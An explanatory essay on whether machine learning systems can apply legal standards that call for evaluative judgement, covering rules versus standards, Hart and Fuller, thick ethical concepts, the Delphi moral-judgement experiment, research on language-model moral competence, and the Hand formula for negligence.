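# Can machine learning apply legal tests that call for evaluative judgement?

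## What is a legal test that requires evaluative judgement?

A legal test is the condition a court checks before it attaches a consequence to what somebody did, such as damages, a sentence or the loss of a licence. Some tests depend almost entirely on facts. A driver who did 52 miles an hour where the limit is 45 broke the limit, and a working speed gun can prove it. Other tests also require evaluative judgement. To find that the same driver failed to take reasonable care, a court has to establish how fast the car was going, how wet the road was and whether children were about, and then judge whether people ought to drive like that in such conditions.

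Machine learning systems, which learn from examples instead of following steps that a programmer wrote, are now very good at many tasks. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have all asked whether these systems can make the further judgement in the driver's case, but they have not always meant the same thing by the question.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, is a legal norm whose conditions people can check with little judgement. A standard, such as reasonable care, leaves whoever applies it to judge what the circumstances require. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives the example of a spill in a grocery store. American law requires the store to take reasonable care for its customers' safety but sets no fixed time, such as three minutes, for mopping up. How long the store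 has depends on the hour, the aisle and how many staff are working.

Lawmakers can often choose between a rule and a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses this choice in terms of who bears which costs, and when. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more afterwards, both for people working out what they may do and for courts judging what they did. Suppose a rule costs D more to draft than a standard and saves s each time somebody has to apply it. Over n occasions, the rule is cheaper if n × s is greater than D. Millions of people choose a driving speed every day, so a numerical speed limit saves more than it costs to set and post on signs. Detailed rules for an accident that happens once in fifty years would probably never save enough to cover the cost of drafting them.

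That sum leaves out notice and flexibility. Kaplow argues that people who can easily find out what a rule means for them are more likely to behave as the lawmaker wanted, whereas what a standard requires may be settled only after they have acted. Flexibility favours standards, because a fixed rule such as a 45 mph limit prohibits a careful driver from going faster on an empty road at dawn but allows someone to drive at 44 in fog.

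Precise rules are hard to draft. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, tries to write a rule to prevent falls on snowy sidewalks, under which whoever operates the land alongside must clear the snow after a snowfall or pay a $400 fine. The draft is too harsh on people whose snow stops at two in the morning, when a noise ordinance might forbid shovelling. It may also let off owners on busy streets who leave the snow to be trampled away by pedestrians, the people the rule was meant to protect. It is also unclear whether a dusting that the wind blows back counts, or when a snowfall with pauses in it has ended. A legislator who writes "take reasonable care to keep the sidewalk safe" leaves these questions to the judge or jury.

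The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a deeper reason for standards in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so they have not settled what they would want in each. Hart argued that rules work where one feature of a situation nearly always outweighs the rest. A legislature can forbid killing, for example, and list a few exceptions such as self-defence. A fixed rule works less well for care on the road, because the burden of a precaution depends on the circumstances. Stopping, looking and listening is usually easy for a driver, but the delay could be fatal if a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital.

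Rules and standards differ only in degree. When courts treat earlier decisions about reasonable care as precedents, the standard slowly becomes more like a rule. The distinction is also only a rough guide to what a computer can handle. Sheppard notes that a tax bracket is easy to program, while the American statute that requires the removal of a permanent resident for a crime of "moral turpitude" is not. But a machine might also be unable to apply a rule that allows fishing only while the stock in certain waters stays above a set number, because nobody can readily count the fish.

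### Vague words and evaluative words

A legal word can be hard to apply because nobody has settled which cases it covers, or because applying it requires a value judgement. People confuse these difficulties, which need different remedies.

The standard example of a rule with unsettled scope comes from Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart said that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. In a later book he used the term open texture for the fact that general words, however carefully chosen, leave their application to some unforeseen cases unsettled. Canons of interpretation reduce this uncertainty but can't eliminate it, because they also consist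 of general words. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, somebody has to decide whether a little of the park's quiet is worth more than the child's fun, because the people who wrote the rule never did.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart, thought that even the core was unsettled. He took Hart to be treating interpretation as largely a matter of fixing what single words refer to. In response, he imagined a working military truck mounted in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller thought nobody could know whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for, as Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. If Fuller was right, even rules require some judgement about purpose, though a speed limit will seldom require much.

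A judge can decide that roller skates are vehicles without approving or disapproving of them, but to call a punishment cruel, in the ordinary sense of the word, is to count something against it. Philosophers call words like "cruel" thick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, thin words such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate a thing but barely describe it, while thick words such as "cruel", "selfish" and "kind" seem to do both at once. A bad act is selfish, for example, only if the person put herself first to some degree. An evaluative standard is one whose key word is thick, such as "reasonable", "cruel" or "unfair".

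We can tell the difficulties apart by asking what would end the disagreement. The town council can end the argument about bicycles by publishing a list. Two people can agree on every fact about a year in solitary confinement, and on the dictionary definition of "cruel", and still disagree about whether the confinement is cruel, because they disagree about what a state may do to its prisoners. A list would end that dispute too, but only by replacing the standard with a rule.

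Philosophers disagree about whether somebody could learn to apply a thick word from descriptions alone. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that the facts are sometimes enough, because anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. A common reply is that the same inference fails for "lewd", a word that many people reject. They can grant that something is an overt sexual display and still refuse to condemn it as lewd, so accepting the description does not commit them to the condemnation.

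John McDowell, another philosopher, argued against the idea that a thick word can be separated into a neutral description and an attitude. If it could, an outsider could learn the description and pick out exactly the things that insiders pick out, without understanding why they care. McDowell thought no outsider could do this, and concluded that the word cannot be separated in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people find such an outsider implausible. But the outsider might now be a computer. If a system sorted new cases just as the insiders do, either McDowell was wrong or the system counts as having understood the point of the word, and it is not obvious which.

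Whether "reasonable" is an evaluative term depends partly on how people use it. Baumgartner and Kneer (2023), in *The meaning of 'reasonable'*, studied how lay people combine it with other adjectives. Their statistical model classed "reasonable" as mostly evaluative but "careful", "ordinary" and "prudent" as descriptive, although jury instructions often use those words interchangeably with "reasonable". This evidence is indirect, because it concerns how people combine words and not what jurors think when they use "reasonable". Usage also seems to vary by profession. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *Examining Evaluativity in Legal Discourse*, compared opinions of the United States Courts of Appeals with Reddit discussions and found that legal professionals use thick adjectives less evaluatively than the public does.

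### Reasonable care, and cruel and unusual punishment

Negligence is part of tort law, under which injured people can claim compensation from those responsible. According to Jaeger's *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021), a claimant must show that she suffered an injury, that the defendant owed her a duty, that he breached it, and that the breach caused the injury, both in fact and closely enough for the law to hold him responsible ("proximate cause"). Duty and breach both involve the reasonable person, an imagined person whose conduct the court compares with the defendant's. This standard mostly does not vary with the defendant's own abilities. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer ignored repeated warnings about his badly built haystack, which caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had done his best, but the English court held him liable because a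 man of ordinary prudence would have done better. Courts make allowances for children and for physical disabilities such as blindness, and they expect more of a doctor than of a passer-by, but they generally make no allowance for poor judgement or cognitive disability.

Theorists disagree about what the reasonable person would do. One view is that he does what people do on average; the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote of "a certain average of conduct". The usual counterexample is the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, in which the court warned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new safety devices. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, call the simple averaging view plainly false, though they note that many theories give custom some weight. Others hold the reasonable person to an ideal, such as the conduct of the community's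 better members or the terms that free and equal people could accept from one another. Economists of law say that he takes the precautions that cost less than the harm they can be expected to prevent, a rule known as the Hand formula. Automating a test based on averages requires records of what people do, while automating one based on an ideal requires some account of how people ought to treat each other, for which there is no universally accepted dataset.

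The Eighth Amendment to the United States Constitution, in force since 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", a phrase its drafters took from the English Bill of Rights of 1689. "Unusual" seems measurable by counting how many states allow a punishment and how often courts impose it. "Cruel" is a standard example of a thick word. American courts interpret the phrase so that the meaning of cruelty can change with society's standards. As a task for a machine, applying this test differs from deciding negligence. Lay juries decide many negligence cases, while judges decide whether a punishment is constitutional, and a single Supreme Court ruling can bind the whole country. The test also judges what the state does to a person, rather than what one private person did to another.

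Neither test is exotic. Some others of the kind:

- good faith, the duty of honest and fair dealing between parties to a contract;
- unconscionability, on which a court may refuse to enforce a grossly unfair bargain;
- proportionality, which in many constitutional systems limits how far a government may restrict a right for the sake of some aim;
- the best interests of the child, by which judges settle custody;
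- the many other uses of "reasonable", among which Tobia and colleagues count public nuisance, dangerous products, the time allowed for accepting an offer, and provocation as a defence in criminal law.

### Formalism and realism

Judges may approach these tests differently. Formalism means deciding by the stated law alone, whatever the judge thinks of the result. Realism is the view that judges are also influenced by justice, policy and the parties' circumstances. A formalist judge finds that the truck on its plinth is a vehicle and orders it out of the park, even if she feels sorry for the veterans. A realist would expect many judges to sympathise with the veterans first and then choose a reading of "vehicle" that lets the truck stay.

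Formalism and realism are not strict opposites, because formalism is a way of deciding cases and realism is a claim about how judges actually decide them. Someone can believe the claim and still wish that judges behaved otherwise. Hart regarded formalism as a vice, an attempt to hide the choices that open texture forces on judges. He credited the American realists of the 1930s with showing what happens when courts decide cases, but thought they exaggerated.

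Evaluative standards are awkward for formalists because the stated law contains so little. Tobia and colleagues report the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that "reasonable" deliberately leaves the question to the ordinary reasons that bear on the case, rather than to law. A judge who wants to rely on law alone can follow precedents and official definitions, but where those run out, she has no law left to apply. Realism also raises a concern about training a machine on past decisions, because whatever influenced the judges, including things they left out of their opinions, helped shape the results.

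### How trained systems produce an answer

A trained classifier sorts items into a fixed set of categories. Its developers collect examples and label each one with the answer they want. For a legal classifier, the examples are usually descriptions of past cases and the labels are what the courts decided. The program turns each description into numbers, combines them using a large set of adjustable weights, and gives each possible label a score. During training, it repeatedly compares its scores with the true labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developers then test it on cases they left out of training. Baumgartner and Kneer's model was a small classifier of this type. It learned to distinguish kinds of adjective by how positive or negative the adjectives paired with them tend to be, in phrases like "reasonable and fair", and then predicted which kind "reasonable"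 was.

Ground truth is the set of answers that developers treat as correct. In a legal classifier, the label records only what a court decided, so if the court got the case wrong, the program learns the mistake.

A large language model is first trained on a different task, continuing text. Developers split enormous amounts of writing into short pieces called tokens and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Further training, on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's attempts, makes a helpful reply the likely continuation of a question. Many current models also write out pages of working first and build the final answer on it.

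The same question can get different answers because the software usually picks among the likely tokens partly by chance. Patel and colleagues therefore asked each model every question twenty times and examined how much the answers varied. The model's use of the word "reasonable" comes from the judgments, textbooks, advertisements and quarrels it was trained on, together with its later training, and not from a programmer's definition.

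### Four things that applying a standard can mean

In the earlier grocery spill example, a jar of oil breaks on the floor, and a customer slips twenty-five minutes later and sues. Someone who asks a machine to apply the standard of reasonable care to this case could want four quite different things.

The store's insurer wants to know what the court will do. Computer scientists use the term "legal judgment prediction" for forecasting a court's decision from a description of the case. A system succeeds if its forecasts match decisions it has not seen. Ideally, its confidence is also accurate, so that outcomes it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Its forecasts should match the court's decisions even when those decisions are wrong. If juries in that county are hard on supermarket chains, a good forecaster takes that into account.

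A trial lawyer might want to know how long ordinary people think a store may leave oil on the floor. An estimate of this is tested against a survey, and a good one has to match the spread of people's answers as well as the middle. Patel and colleagues compare whole distributions of answers because their questions have no uniquely correct number. Researchers who replace human survey subjects with language model sessions call the sessions simulated respondents and the method silicon sampling.

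When a court must decide whether the store pays, success means that a decision-maker with the authority to rule reaches the right result on grounds the law allows. There is no definitive set of correct answers to check against, since past verdicts and majorities can both be wrong. Hart thought that difficult cases under a very general standard have no single correct answer, only reasonable compromises between conflicting interests. If so, the rate of agreement with human judges cannot be the only measure of success. The reasons given also matter, as does whether similar cases get similar results.

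Last, suppose the store has a cleaning robot two aisles away, which has to decide whether to leave its current task and deal with the spill. No court has ruled on the spill, and nobody has written up the facts. People have always had to apply the standard of care this way. As Hart pointed out, it leaves individuals to strike the balance for themselves, subject to later correction by a court. The robot's software succeeds if it takes the precautions a reasonable person would have taken with the same information, even in situations its builders did not foresee, and without disrupting the shop over trivial hazards. Predicting jury verdicts perfectly would not be enough, because where juries seldom find against stores, the forecast would show little legal risk in leaving the oil on the floor.

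## Why is moral judgement hard for computers, and do the same reasons apply to law?

Evaluative legal standards, such as reasonable care and cruel punishment, require courts to answer moral questions, so whatever makes moral judgement hard for a computer ought to make these standards hard to apply as well. Writers have pointed to four difficulties: there is no agreed set of answers, moral judgement may not reduce to rules, the facts that matter often go unmentioned, and a record of what people have judged does not by itself show what they ought to judge. Judges face these difficulties too, but they have powers and procedures that someone with a private moral problem lacks.

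### Disagreement and ground truth

Training a classifier on moral questions requires ground truth, which may not exist. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) criticise Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. They recall an old contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the mean guess fell very near the true weight. Anyone could check that guess with scales, but there is no comparable way to check whether a son may cut off contact with his parents. If 60% of people say he may, that shows only what people think. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat moral questions like the weight of an ox.

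Disagreement is a problem even for someone who trusts the crowd's moral judgements. A pollster can report that opinion splits 60 to 40, but a system that has to give one verdict on each situation must discard one of the answers or contradict itself from one situation to the next. Talat and colleagues conclude that a wide range of opinions is a strength in a survey but a defect when the aim is to extract a single moral code.

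Lawyers disagree as well. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, define a hard legal question as one on which competent legal experts are likely to disagree. For examples, they took five appeals each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all with at least one dissenting judge. A tester can count how often a model answers easy questions correctly, but Suttle and Lillis hold that hard questions have no ground truth, so they measured how far a model's decision depends on the quality of the advocates.

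But a court has to decide, and its decision ends the dispute, which moral argument seldom does. Suppose two of three appeal judges find that a landlord failed to take reasonable care when he left a stair light broken for four days. The injured tenant gets her damages, and once the time for any further appeal has run out, the landlord generally can't reopen the case on the ground that the dissenting judge reasoned better. The ruling gives the developer of a legal classifier a usable label, "liable", but nobody has the authority to issue such a ruling about the son and his parents.

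The label does not show whether the two judges were right. Appeals correct some mistakes, but the highest court can also be wrong, and no court sits above it to correct it. A label that records only the result also omits the dissent, so a two-to-one decision looks the same as a unanimous one. This matters little to an insurer who wants to know what courts will do, but it matters more to a judge who wants help deciding, because she needs that help in the divided cases.

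### Can moral judgement be codified?

Some philosophers think that moral judgement cannot be codified, meaning reduced to a finite list of principles that somebody could apply without further judgement. Opponents of autonomous weapons have used this idea against machines. They argue that a robot follows step-by-step instructions, so it would need the complete list to have moral judgement, and no such list exists.

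The best-known argument for the impossibility comes from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) sets it out. Dancy holds that a fact that is a reason to do something in one case can be a reason against it in another, or no reason at all, a view he calls holism about reasons. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it. But the humour may not count in its favour at all if the remark would also be offensive, and it may count for more than usual if the company is too sombre.

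In a negligence case, the effect of a "wet floor" sign depends on the other facts. The sign normally helps the store, because the store can say it warned its customers. But if the sign had stood over spilled oil for twenty-five minutes, it also proves that the staff knew about the spill and left it there. If the customer who slipped was blind, the sign was no precaution for her.

Holism does not show that codification is impossible. Generalists, who defend moral principles, reply that the reversals may follow a pattern and that the list of exceptions may be finite. On one reading, Kant held such a view. He thought the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour whenever the act is consistent with his basic moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy answered that even if such principles existed, holism would make them "cosmic accidents". Generalists deny this, and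 neither side has shown whether the list of exceptions is finite.

John McDowell's outsider, who tries to learn a thick word from neutral descriptions, faces a different obstacle. However many cruel acts we describe neutrally, there may be no neutral way to group just those acts together. The list may include a beating, a taunt and a withheld letter, but not a surgeon's incision that hurts more than any of them. Philosophers call this shapelessness, and it would explain why the outsider fails. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who believes thick concepts cannot be broken down into simpler parts must also accept shapelessness, and with it a radical holism.

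In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen separates a weak reading of the claim that evaluative words are shapeless from a strong one. On the weak reading, no neutral pattern is part of the meaning of "cruel", so a person can understand the word without knowing of any such pattern. On the strong reading, even someone who knew of every possible cruel act could find no neutral pattern among them. Only the strong reading threatens machine learning, because a trained system learns from examples, not definitions. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong reading in the literature and says he doesn't know whether it is true. He also argues that shapelessness, if it is real, is not special to evaluative words. The things we call beliefs or pains may have nothing in common that can be stated without psychological words, yet language models use the word "belief" competently.

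Uncodifiability is therefore a serious objection to a program made of written rules, but a much weaker one to a trained model. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, when they explain why they used examples to build Delphi. They recall that early AI researchers tried to write intelligence down as logical rules and got systems that broke on the variety of real inputs. A trained model can respond to combinations of features that nobody has put into words. McDowell wrote, somewhat similarly, that good people know what to do "not by applying universal principles" but by seeing situations in a distinctive way. Generalists point out that we can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules. The comparison is encouraging for machines, since language models write grammatical English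 without being given a complete grammar.

A small piece of evidence comes from *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), a study of how to predict people's answers to moral dilemmas. A neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable weights, predicted the answers better than a simpler model built from stated principles. The researchers picked out the dilemmas on which the network did much better, worked out what they had in common, and added six new principles to the simpler model. Its accuracy reached 77.1%, nearly as high as the network's. For these dilemmas at least, people's judgements had a pattern that the original principles missed, and the researchers could write most of it down after comparing the two models' predictions.

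If the strong reading of shapelessness were true, a trained model presumably could not succeed on purely neutral descriptions, except by luck, because it is a finite device that turns descriptions into answers. Real descriptions are seldom purely neutral, though. A witness statement may already contain the word "callous". Human judges are also finite, yet they go on to decide new cases. Some generalists argue from this that morality must be patterned, with a limited number of considerations that affect each other in regular ways, because otherwise nobody could be reliably wise about unfamiliar situations. Their critics deny that anyone is that reliable.

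Holism does give a reason to worry about cases unlike the training examples. If one extra fact can reverse the significance of another, a model trained on many cases in which a wet-floor sign was evidence of care may misjudge the first case in which staff put up a sign to avoid mopping.

Courts cope with this difficulty by deciding one case at a time, so a judge doesn't have to list in advance every circumstance in which a sign would count against a store. She can use precedents to see how similar facts have counted before, and she can distinguish a precedent, or decline to follow it, when some fact in the new case makes a relevant difference. But deciding which differences are relevant takes the same judgement that Dancy and McDowell thought nobody could write down, so deciding case by case does not remove the difficulty.

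### Facts that nobody mentions

Judging a situation well usually requires first noticing what matters in it. Tests of machine judgement tend to skip this step. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that researchers test language models on prepackaged scenarios with the morally relevant features already highlighted. They add that researchers have not properly tested whether a model can recognise that it needs more information.

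Delphi's inputs were shorter still, often a single phrase. Talat and colleagues give the example of "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", which may mean using a cheeseburger as the weapon or stabbing someone who has one. "Should I do my homework?" may be a question about what I want, what would serve my goals, or what the rules require, and only the last could be an ethical question. Longer descriptions would help, but perhaps not enough. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they acted them out in virtual reality than when they read them. They also doubt that anyone can say in advance which parts of the context a decision will depend on.

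Courts have elaborate procedures for dealing with this difficulty. The customer who slipped sets out in her pleadings what she says happened, and the store replies with what it disputes. Each side then looks for evidence that helps it. The store's lawyer will not volunteer that the only cleaner was at lunch with nobody covering, but the customer's lawyer can ask for the staff rota. Suttle and Lillis describe the principle behind this, that a decision-maker must hear both sides. Lawyers now treat the principle mainly as a matter of fairness to the parties, but when it originated in classical times it was equally a way to get the answer right.

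The burden of proof lets a court decide a case even when a fact stays unknown. In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant generally has to show that her version is more likely true than not. If it matters how long the oil had been there and nobody can tell, she may lose for that reason alone. There is no such default when a friend wants moral advice about a half-remembered quarrel.

So by the time a judge has to decide, lawyers have already picked out many of the relevant facts. Suttle and Lillis gave each of their models three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument, which an earlier model had summarised from the judges' own opinions. A model that decides sensibly on such material has shown that it can weigh facts other people selected, but not that it would have identified the need for the rota. A litigant without a lawyer may miss that too. The store's cleaning robot gets no pleadings,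 only a camera view of an aisle, and it has to detect both the oil and the child running towards it.

### Past judgements and right ones

Even a complete and unanimous record of moral opinion would only show what people believe, and they may be wrong. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that the universal belief of one age can look so absurd to a later one that people wonder how anybody ever believed it. They mention the nineteenth-century justifications of slavery and, as a present-day case, hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe. A model trained on typical opinion in such a place could learn the prejudice, and with more data of the same kind it would only learn it more exactly.

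Talat and colleagues also object to how such a model reaches its answers. Societies have revised their moral views through dissent and debate, as they did over slavery. They call a moral code computed from existing judgements "populism without democracy", because it appeals to majority opinion but gives nobody a chance to take part or answer back.

Law differs from morality most in the weight it gives to past judgements. A lower court generally has a reason to follow a higher court's decision on a point of law, even if the judge thinks that decision was mistaken, whereas most people's past approval of a practice is hardly a moral reason to approve of it today. For a lower-court judge, a database of past decisions is therefore partly a record of what the law is, and a system that has learned to follow binding precedents has learned something the judge is supposed to do.

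This authority is limited, especially for evaluative standards. A ruling that four days was too long to leave a stair light broken does not settle whether two days would be. Higher courts can overrule their own decisions, and jury verdicts do not bind later juries. Under these standards, a jury has to decide whether the landlord took reasonable care, not whether earlier juries would have thought so. Because the constitutional meaning of cruelty can change, an answer that was correct when a court gave it may no longer be correct.

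### The Delphi experiment

Delphi is the best-known attempt to train a machine directly on moral opinion. The Allen Institute for AI released it publicly in October 2021, according to the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs. Its makers took the idea from a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Rawls suggested that a philosopher could collect many people's judgements about many cases and look for patterns in them, but he never carried this out.

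The researchers combined several existing datasets into what they called the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Talat and colleagues report that many of the situations came from Reddit, especially from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and that paid online workers supplied the judgements. Where the datasets gave details of these workers, most were white and American. The researchers started from a language model with 11 billion adjustable weights that already had training in common-sense questions, and trained it further on the Norm Bank. Talat and colleagues describe this kind of training as minimising the quantity

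−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ),

where sₙ is the nth situation, jₙ is the worker's judgement of it, and p is the probability that the model gives to that judgement. The sum gets smaller as the model gives more probability to whatever the workers answered. Nothing in the formula depends on whether they answered well.

Delphi could take context into account. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It called mowing the lawn late at night rude, but not if the neighbours couldn't hear. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that added context to simple actions. In every comparison, the added context moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and agreement was 74.5% when the size of the change was also counted. Dancy had this kind of reversal in mind, and Delphi handled many of them without a written rule, though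 only in one-line descriptions.

On new examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi was right 92.8% of the time. The general-purpose language model GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when its prompt included sample questions and answers, and the later GPT-4 scored 79.5% without samples. For Delphi's figure, the researchers asked three online workers whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible and took the majority view. "Right" therefore means acceptable to people much like those who supplied the training data. The comparison with GPT-4 also favours Delphi, which was trained on more than a million questions of the same type.

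Delphi failed in several ways. It had trouble with unusual requests, such as whether genocide would be acceptable if it created jobs. The Carnegie Council found its sense of scale odd, because it called $15 million an okay amount to spend on Christmas presents for one's children and only $15 billion wasteful. Delphi also judged eating with the left hand in India "normal", though people there consider it unclean. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers admitting that Delphi struggled with possibly unlawful acts. They said that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but an emergency might. Courts have to draw that sort of distinction all the time in negligence cases.

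To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues paired 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 groups, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of these sentences, most often when they concerned people who were poor or homeless. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the disagreement evidently arose because Delphi interpreted the original sentences as descriptions of how the world treats poor people. The model had partly learned the difference between what happens and what ought to happen, but its choice between the two depended on the word "should".

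Critics attacked the project itself as well as Delphi's outputs. Within days of the release the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept terms before asking anything. Talat and colleagues argued that better accuracy could not fix the project's problems. The training data mixed morality with other matters; for example, Delphi said it was bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy. Nobody was accountable for the verdicts, because the workers who supplied the original judgements neither controlled nor knew about the new ones the model derived from them. The researchers described Delphi as a model of people's opinions, but its answers took the form "It's wrong", which amounts to telling people how to behave. Talat and colleagues held that any system producing moral judgements sets norms, whatever its makers intend.

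That last objection goes too far if it covers every forecast of moral opinion, since a sentence such as "most American respondents would call this wrong" describes opinion without setting a norm. But it is a fair objection to Delphi as visitors encountered it, because the answer "It's wrong" doesn't indicate whose opinion it is.

In 2021 the researchers introduced Delphi as a network "trained directly to reason about descriptive ethical judgments", but the 2025 version of the paper, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes a system trained to predict the moral judgements of American participants. They also built two successors. For one, Delphi+, they took 78,131 questions the public had asked, many about race or gender, had workers correct the answers, and trained the model on the results. Disagreement with the human-rights sentences fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

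The other successor to Delphi adds written principles. It breaks a description such as "mass genocide for the greater good" into parts and paraphrases, collects Delphi's verdict on each, and also applies rules such as "do not kill", which the researchers adapted from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It then looks for the final judgement that leaves the fewest logical conflicts among all these verdicts. It did 3.7% better than Delphi on a set of strongly charged trick questions, but 2.0% worse on ordinary Norm Bank questions. The researchers had set out to learn morality from examples, and they presented the addition of rules as a step towards Rawls's later view that ethics must work "from both ends", with principles and judgements used to correct each other. They also wrote that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to anyone's decisions.

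### Acceptable answers and moral competence

Researchers now mostly test general-purpose language models, which were not trained on a Norm Bank and can explain their answers at length. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) notes that until recently many people thought a machine would need either a hand-programmed moral theory or some special method of learning values to understand morality. Good answers from these models have raised the question of what such answers are evidence of, which Delphi's one-line verdicts hardly raised.

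In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally acceptable, and it is competent if it produces such answers for the right reasons. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives the example of a model that helps to allocate organs for transplant. Nobody can test such a model on every future patient. The researchers argue that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that its performance will hold up at scale.

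Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to obtaining that proof. The first, the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it and still pass the same tests. The second is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, including some that are not moral. The third is pluralism. People all over the world use these models and hold many different moral outlooks, and, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a model can also answer from several incompatible outlooks instead of from one stable position.

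Some groups have tried to measure moral competence anyway. Kilov and colleagues score five abilities separately: identifying the relevant features, weighing them, stating the moral reasons those features provide, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising what information is missing. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes examining structural conditions of a model's judgements, instead of comparing the model with people, before anyone chooses which values it should have. This avoids having to agree on the right answers first. But structure can't be all there is to competence, because a callous judge's decisions can also be consistent and well structured.

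Researchers also disagree about how well current models do. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* argues that recent papers have overstated the evidence against the models. Those papers asked models open-ended questions and graded the replies with rubrics, which are lists of the considerations a good answer should mention. The critique argues that the questions did not draw out everything the models could offer, and that the human-written rubrics gave no credit for some reasonable points. When leading models wrote rubrics themselves, they included 83–89% of the considerations in the human-written ones. This is good evidence that models know what is relevant to a moral problem once somebody has described it, but weaker evidence that they weigh each consideration properly or would notice it in a cluttered file.

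Legal procedure reduces some of these obstacles. A trial court applies the law of one jurisdiction, so it need not satisfy every moral outlook in the world, and rules of evidence keep out some considerations that might otherwise sway it. The facsimile problem remains, because many courts have to give reasons and a language model can write fluent reasons for either side of the landlord's case. An insurer who only wants forecasts can ignore this problem and check the model against later verdicts. For a court that wants a decision, the problem matters unless right answers are enough, and philosophers dispute whether they are.

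### How far legal institutions help

Legal institutions do most about disagreement and missing facts, and least about codification.

| Difficulty | What law supplies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree, and no agreed ground truth exists | A court with authority to decide, and a right of appeal in many cases | The decision may be wrong, and a label that records only the result hides how divided the judges were |
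| Moral judgement may resist codification | Decisions one case at a time, with precedents that judges can follow or distinguish | Somebody has to see when a new fact reverses the significance of an old one, and a trained model may miss this in cases unlike its examples |
| Relevant facts go unstated or unnoticed | Pleadings, evidence from opposing sides, and a burden of proof for whatever stays unknown | Parties overlook facts, and a machine acting outside court has to notice them for itself |
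| Past judgements may not be right ones | Precedent, which gives some past decisions legal authority | Precedents run out, courts overrule them, and the standards ask what is reasonable or cruel, not what people used to think |

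## Can a standard be turned into rules or formulas?

Philosophers have not settled whether moral judgement can be reduced to a finite list of principles. Judges, computer scientists and car engineers have still tried to reduce particular legal standards, mostly reasonable care, to rules or formulas, the best known of which is one line long.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour after men from a tug had adjusted her lines. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore the previous afternoon. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, had to decide whether her owner had been careless. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll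 Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

B < P × L.

Economists of law take P to be the amount by which the precaution would lower the probability of harm. Suppose a landlord could fit a better light on a dark stair for $300, and it would cut the chance of a bad fall from 3% to 2%, so P is 0.01. If a fall would cost the tenant $20,000, the light would prevent an expected loss of 0.01 × $20,000, or $200. That is less than $300, so the landlord may leave the stair as it is. If a fall would cost more than $30,000, he is negligent if he doesn't fit the light, because it would prevent an expected loss of more than $300.

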